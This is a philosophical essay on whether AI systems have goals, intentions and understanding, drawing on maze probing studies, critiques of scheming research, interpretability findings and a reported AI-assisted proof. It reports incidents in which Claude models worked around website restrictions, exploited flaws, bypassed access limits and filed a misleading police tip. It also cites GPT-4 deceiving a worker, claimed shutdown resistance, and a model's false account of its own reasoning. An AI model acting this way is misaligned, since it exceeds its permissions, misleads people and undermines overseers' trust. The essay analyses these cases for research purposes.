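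The test therefore works only if the intervention changes the outcome and nothing else that matters. Braitenberg's aggressive vehicle shows the same problem. If we "destroy the lamp" by putting out its light, the vehicle stops, as though it had got what it wanted. A thermostat also passes, since it leaves the heating off in a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with their main definition only for an agent that makes the best choice under every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. They think GPT-4 came close enough to this, but the explosives case gives some reason for doubt.

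### A language model in a maze

If a machine has a state that represents an outcome, that state must be somewhere inside it, so it makes sense to look for it there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a map written in text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The maps ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model attempted each of 300 maps ten times.

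The researchers compared each of the model's moves with the best available ones. About 97 per cent of moves were optimal on the smallest maps and about 79 per cent on the largest. The share was 100 per cent on open floors and 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on a habit such as going right.

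In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, some of its apparent goals came from its training rather than from the task.

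The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs that try to read information from the numbers inside the model. The best probe identified what was on each square about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much worse at finding the walls. About 82 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the map the probe recovered. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the recovered one. This suggests that when the model made a wrong move, it was often still pursuing the goal but had a wrong picture of the maze.

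That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map. Even on a map with the goal in a random place, a quarter to a half of the mistakes might count as optimal. The model's moves also fitted the real map better than the recovered one, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model was using.

Another probe tested for plans. It correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It correctly predicted all of the next five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So there was a faint trace of a plan several steps long.

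The evidence is weakest on whether these states guide the choice of action. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal numbers with numbers from a map where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the numbers in a single layer where the probes had found the information had no effect. Arghal and colleagues conclude that they have not established a causal link. They also studied only one model, in an artificial task where it could see the whole maze. Their results support the claim that the model represented the goal and acted in a way that suited it, but only weakly support the claim that the representation produced the action.

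### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Some critics doubt that there is an objective fact about which goals a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that runs through a maze towards a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so comparing the mouse's behaviour with the best strategy doesn't reveal its goal. They also doubt that looking inside the system helps much. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese.

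They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from each network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect a goal to leave a recognisable sign in every machine. But it is only weak evidence against the maze study, which examined the activity of a single network during a task, not the fixed settings of many networks.

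The problem of which cheese the mouse wants also arises for people. The walker in the kitchen may want that particular cup or any clean one, and we can find out by offering another. Further questions, such as whether a slightly chipped cup would do, may have no answer until they come up, but there can still be a fact about whether the walker wants a cup. Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that a measurement of goal-directedness depends on which goals the researcher thought to test. They recommend watching how agents behave together in realistic simulations, which would at least test more possibilities than a maze does.

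### Chimpanzees, actors and dogs

Other critics think the question is reasonable but do not accept the usual evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her teachers took this as a new phrase. Herbert Terrace later systematically analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

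Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. Fewer people mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it wavers, they may report that it resists being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered between two desserts after similarly conflicting advice, and they want experiments to include such comparisons. Mario Giulianelli, a co-author, later led the maze study, which compared matched maps with and without the useless key.

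Their criticisms are fair, but they bear more on scheming than on intention. The objection that a model was only following instructions counts against the claim that it was scheming, but not against the claim that it intended to finish the task. A person who fetches a cup on request also intends to fetch it. Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, whose conduct on stage tells us little about their own desires. But an actor who plays a murderer does intend to cross the stage and pick up the knife.

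Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a language model's beliefs are harder to infer than an animal's. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. Its apparent beliefs can change with a few words in the prompt, and it may respond to a description of a situation by playing a part. In a plain conversation it also only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, we have no other behaviour to show which statement it believed.

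Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog to illustrate the difference between a trained response and a plan. The dog whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation is more likely. They suggest similar experiments on models, and more study of models that act as well as talk.

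Unstable beliefs make it hard to say what a model is like in general, but they are less of an obstacle to ascribing a particular intention, because an intention need only last as long as the action it guides. Someone who decides to make tea and forgets a minute later did intend to make it. Similarly, a model that pursues one outcome for an hour, through several setbacks, could have an intention for that hour even if a different prompt would have led it to pursue something else.

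### Agency without an escape from mechanism

None of these critics argues that being a machine rules out having intentions. Christian List, whose work with Menzies identified causes as difference-makers, explains in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) why that argument would fail. He points out that people are also made of parts that intend nothing, their cells, so if people have intentions, a mechanical make-up cannot prevent a machine from having them.

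List proposes three conditions for free will. The system must act on states like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. Even if the exact state of a program's memory fixes its next step, a description of its goals and information may leave several steps open, and List thinks these are the alternatives that matter. People with a more demanding view of freedom will object that the alternatives exist only because the description leaves something out. This dispute does not affect whether the program has intentions, since they require only the first and third conditions.

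List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because a description of its switch explains its behaviour just as well. He thinks a chess computer also fails, because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play equally well. Many current AI systems may pass. List also answers the complaint that language models only respond to prompts. He replies that a hibernating animal does nothing for months but is still an agent when it wakes up.

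List says that if a system is so complex that we cannot in practice explain it without mentioning intentions, we have the same reason to call it an agent as we have with people. Taken alone, this would be another argument from ignorance, since storms are also complex but are not agents. The case for agency has to rest on how well intentions explain the system's behaviour, and on evidence that the goals in that explanation make a difference to the behaviour. List's third condition requires such evidence, which would still count if engineers later traced every step in the chips.

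Intentions may also come in degrees. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, then averaging the scores. They intend the scale for deciding how much human supervision a system needs, but nobody has validated it yet. The average can be misleading, because a system that scored 0 for purpose but 4, 4, 4 and 3 for the rest would average 3.0, which is in the second-highest of five bands, even though it was not pursuing anything.

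### Models that went round a restriction

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed limits on access to public data. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

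"Unintended" here means that Anthropic did not intend the actions, which leaves open whether the models did. News reports were worded less cautiously. The title of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, implies that the agents had an intention, because nobody can try to do something without intending to.

The models behaved more like Romeo than like the filings, since they found another way when something blocked the direct one. That is some evidence that they were pursuing an outcome, but a brainless frog also gets round obstacles. The evidence would be stronger if a model that received the data from another source left the restriction alone. By Ward and colleagues' test, it would then have intended to get the data, and to get past the restriction as a means. If it kept trying to get past the restriction when it already had the data, some other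 goal or a trained habit would be more likely. It would also help to know whether models found different ways round different kinds of restriction, and whether they stopped when someone cancelled the task. Researchers could look inside a model for a state that represents the missing data, and check whether altering that state changes what the model does.

A model can intend to get past a restriction without intending to break a rule. It might mistake a website's refusal for a technical fault, as a person might push hard on a locked door, thinking it was stuck. Like Louis, it would then not have intended what it did under the description that makes it wrong. If the model wrote that it lacked permission and then carried on, that would be evidence that it knew, but not proof, because what a model writes does not always reflect what produced its action. A better test would be to change the message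 to read clearly as either "forbidden" or "out of order" and compare how often models carried on in each case.

One incident is harder to interpret. IANS reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote in a tip to a police department that it might have information about a homicide and remembered seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty. A person who did this would almost certainly mean to mislead the police. But the model may only have learned to fill in forms with suitable text, in which case it could have intended to complete the form without intending anyone to believe what it wrote. It would help to repeat the task on a copy of the site with a notice that nobody will read the tips. If the model still wrote the same tip, an intention to deceive would be an unlikely explanation.

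*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, July 2026) described security tests in which a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet, and models gained access to real systems. One model stopped when it saw that its target had nothing to do with its task. We would expect a model to stop there if it was pursuing the assigned task and had taken the real system for part of it, but not if it wanted to break into whatever it could reach.

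The difference matters for preventing the next incident. If models carry on because they mistake a prohibition for a fault, clearer messages should stop most of them. If they recognise the prohibition but carry on because they are pursuing the task, clearer messages will do little, and engineers will have to change how the models weigh a task against a rule.

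## Whether a known mechanism rules out understanding

Whether a clearer message would stop a model seems to depend on whether the model understands it, and many people think no language model understands anything. They usually argue that we know how the machine works and that it only computes, so it understands nothing. Spinoza's opponents, by contrast, argued from ignorance, crediting a mind because they knew of no mechanism.

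### The mill, the room and the onion

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until we can walk into it as we would a mill. Inside we find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

Leibniz's argument is weak if it only reports what a visitor to the mill would see. Someone walking through a chess computer the size of a mill would see nothing resembling a threat to a queen, even while the computer was threatening one. But Leibniz meant that shapes and motions could never explain a perception, however well the visitor understood them. If he was right, the same holds for a brain, which we could also enlarge and walk through. His argument therefore gives no reason to treat computers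 differently from brains.

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, but people pass him questions in Chinese, and by following rules for matching the shapes of the characters, he puts together answers as good as a native speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese, so he concluded that a computer would not come to understand it by running a program with the same rules.

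Critics usually reply that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors without understanding any more than before. The critics think his head would then contain two separate sets of abilities, and that questioning him in English tests only one. The scale of the computation also makes intuitions about the case hard to trust. A language model with 10 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 20 billion arithmetical steps for each word or part of a word. At one step a second, Searle would need more than 600 years to write a single word.

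Searle thought that a machine could understand, and he regarded the brain as one that does. He held that the brain must have causal powers that no program provides merely by running, but he could not say what those powers were.

In 1950 Alan Turing compared the mind to an onion. If we can explain one of its operations mechanically, we may say that it is not the real mind and strip it off like a skin to look underneath. Then we explain the next operation and strip that off too. Turing asked whether we would ever reach the real mind or only "the skin which has nothing in it", in which case the whole mind is mechanical. He did not offer this as a proof, and called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief". Still, if we define the mind so that an ability stops being mental once someone explains it, no discovery could show that a mechanism has a mind.

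### "It only predicts the next word"

The current version of the argument, with its unstated step filled in, is:

1. A language model writes by predicting one word, or part of a word, after another.
2. This process fully explains everything it writes.
3. Whatever has a complete mechanical explanation lacks understanding.
4. So a language model understands nothing.

Step 1 is true but incomplete. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts it as a description of the mechanism but adds that later training changes the predictions and that a model connected to tools can use its predictions to choose actions.

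Step 3 is the weak one, and people rarely state it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that a mechanical explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete and the mechanical one is better. We can explain a person's conversation by the activity of nerve cells, and few people conclude from this that nobody understands anything. Anyone who uses step 3 against language models must either apply it to people too or explain why mechanism excludes understanding only in machines. Descartes could have answered that human conversation has no complete mechanical explanation, but someone who thinks that brains are mechanisms needs to find some other difference.

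The mechanical explanation is not clearly better either. "It predicted the next word" fits a right answer, a wrong answer and nonsense equally well, much as God's will would have explained the stone's fall wherever it landed. "It can work out what other people believe" is easier to prove wrong, because it implies that the model will also answer other questions about beliefs correctly. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that the mechanical explanation is sometimes better. Models learn from text in which many people describe their feelings, and this may be enough to explain why a model writes that it is in pain.

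### What the training leaves open

A model can predict the next word in very different ways. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly, it might add the numbers or repeat a string it has seen thousands of times, and training rewards both. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) compares this with evolution, where the simple requirements of surviving and reproducing led to animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

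*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a discovery made when a researcher accidentally left a training run going while on holiday. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but after a long time it suddenly began to solve problems it had never seen. Such changes usually come with a simpler internal organisation, as if the network had replaced a list of answers with a rule. The training objective was the same before and after, so no one could have worked out from the objective alone whether the network was using a list or a rule.

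Some mechanisms count against understanding, but merely finding a mechanism does not. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If we found such a table inside a chatbot, we should stop saying that it understood us, however good its conversation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The part that handles 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of a journal and has to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

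This is a mechanical explanation of how the model adds, and it would be odd to take it as proof that the model can't add. It also shows that the model's reports about its own workings are unreliable. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation was plausible but false, like those given by the shoppers who praised the stockings on the right.

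### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". If the model chose each word without regard to what came later, it would have had to find a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

To see what it did, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million *features*, components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, the line tended to end in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it also changed. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the second line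 ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their features missed some plans. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present.

Anthropic researchers have since repeated the experiment with a different method on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe its internal states in words and another to reconstruct the states from the descriptions. They edited the description at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", and altered the model's state to match. This worked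 about half the time, and the most common endings were then "mouse" and "house", although neither rhymes with "grab it". The descriptions are not fully reliable, and one mentioned a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt.

Results from open models, whose internal settings anyone can download, are more mixed. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of these models and found that a change near the end of the first line could alter both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the planned word must also shape the line so that it fits. The Qwen-3 models studied often settled on a rhyming sound early but rarely passed this test. The largest did better on an easier task, writing "an" instead of "a" because it was about to write "accountant".

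In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the state of several models at the line break. But altering that state redirected the rhyme in only one of them, Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept using the last word of the first line. Information can evidently be present at a point where the model doesn't use it, so finding it there does not show that the model is following a plan.

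When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about the rabbit, it was still predicting the next word, but a word it had already selected for later helped to determine the prediction. Nobody could have learned this from the training procedure. Developers know that procedure and every number in the finished model, but nobody yet knows most of the mechanisms that training produces. Critics who say "we know how it works" therefore overstate their case. But enthusiasts who say "nobody knows how it works, so perhaps it understands" are doing what Spinoza complained of, which is attributing whatever nobody can explain to a mind.

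### Arguments that name what is missing

Better arguments against understanding are based on something a language model may lack, such as contact with the things that words refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese. In the linguist Emily Bender's version, retold in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a person who knows no Thai is locked in a library of Thai books. After enough study the person might answer questions by following patterns in the text, but Bender thinks they would never understand the language.

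This argument doesn't depend on the model being a mechanism, and it would apply equally to a soul that had only ever encountered text. The argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. The prisoner could probably learn the Thai numerals from the page numbers, but only because they could already count. They would have a much harder time learning the word for "sour".

It also applies less to models trained on pictures as well as text. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When researchers turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, and it is connected to the bridge itself through photographs. Most people who know about the bridge have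 no closer connection to it than that. A critic can still insist that understanding "sour" or "heavy" requires a body.

A lack of experience can cause particular mistakes. In a test that Keller and Eisenmann describe, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that models made far fewer of these mistakes when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. This supports the critics' view that models lack something people get from seeing, but also suggests that words can supply some of it.

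Another candidate is a stable point of view. A few words in a prompt can change what a model appears to believe, and Freire and colleagues note that accuracy can decline in long conversations. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes a related idea precise by defining understanding as consistency and measuring it with bets. Suppose a model learns from two equally productive authors. One thinks a certain mushroom is poisonous and writes formally 80 per cent of the time. The other thinks it is safe and writes informally 80 per cent of the time. If the model predicts their writing perfectly, it will give "poisonous" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. If it bet at those odds, someone could buy from it, for 20p, a bet that pays £1 if the mushroom is poisonous, sell the same bet back to it for 80p, and make 60p whether or not the mushroom was poisonous.

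The predictor predicts perfectly and still gives inconsistent answers about the mushroom. This is a real objection to the claim that prediction is enough for understanding, and anyone can test for the inconsistency by asking a model the same question in different styles. The objection does not show that models can't understand, because further training might make their answers agree. People also contradict themselves, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* concludes that any reasoner with limited computing power can understand only to a degree.

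A third candidate is consistent use of a concept. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer even in versions where the mother had died. A model that does this is probably repeating a learned answer. But many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. One such slip is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept, whereas failures across many new versions of a problem would be strong evidence.

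### What a proof shows

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

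Checking a proof in Lean takes no more understanding than Searle needed in his room, since Lean only applies rules to symbols. But nobody could find even a thousand-step proof by blind search, because with ten possibilities at each step there would be 10<sup>1000</sup> sequences to try. Alpöge and Claude must have had good ways of telling which steps were promising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

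Beckmann and Queloz distinguish having concepts, knowing particular facts, and grasping principles that unify many facts. The proof is evidence that Claude can grasp principles, at least in mathematics. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared within five days, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This suggests that the original was not long because it worked through a mass of separate cases. Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed that the proof covers a whole family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which suggests that it relies on a general idea rather than a trick that works only once.

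The proof is weak evidence of whether Claude understands "rabbit" or "sour". Numbers have no smell or weight, so a lack of contact with physical things matters least in mathematics. A finished proof is also a poor record of how it was found. Mathematicians usually judge whether a student understands a proof by changing the problem. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, for example, has much of the same symmetry as the Riemann zeta function, but the corresponding hypothesis is false for it. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore use a property that this function lacks, and a student who understands the proof should be able to find the step that fails. If Claude could do this for several such functions, including some invented for the test, that would be better evidence of understanding than the proof alone.
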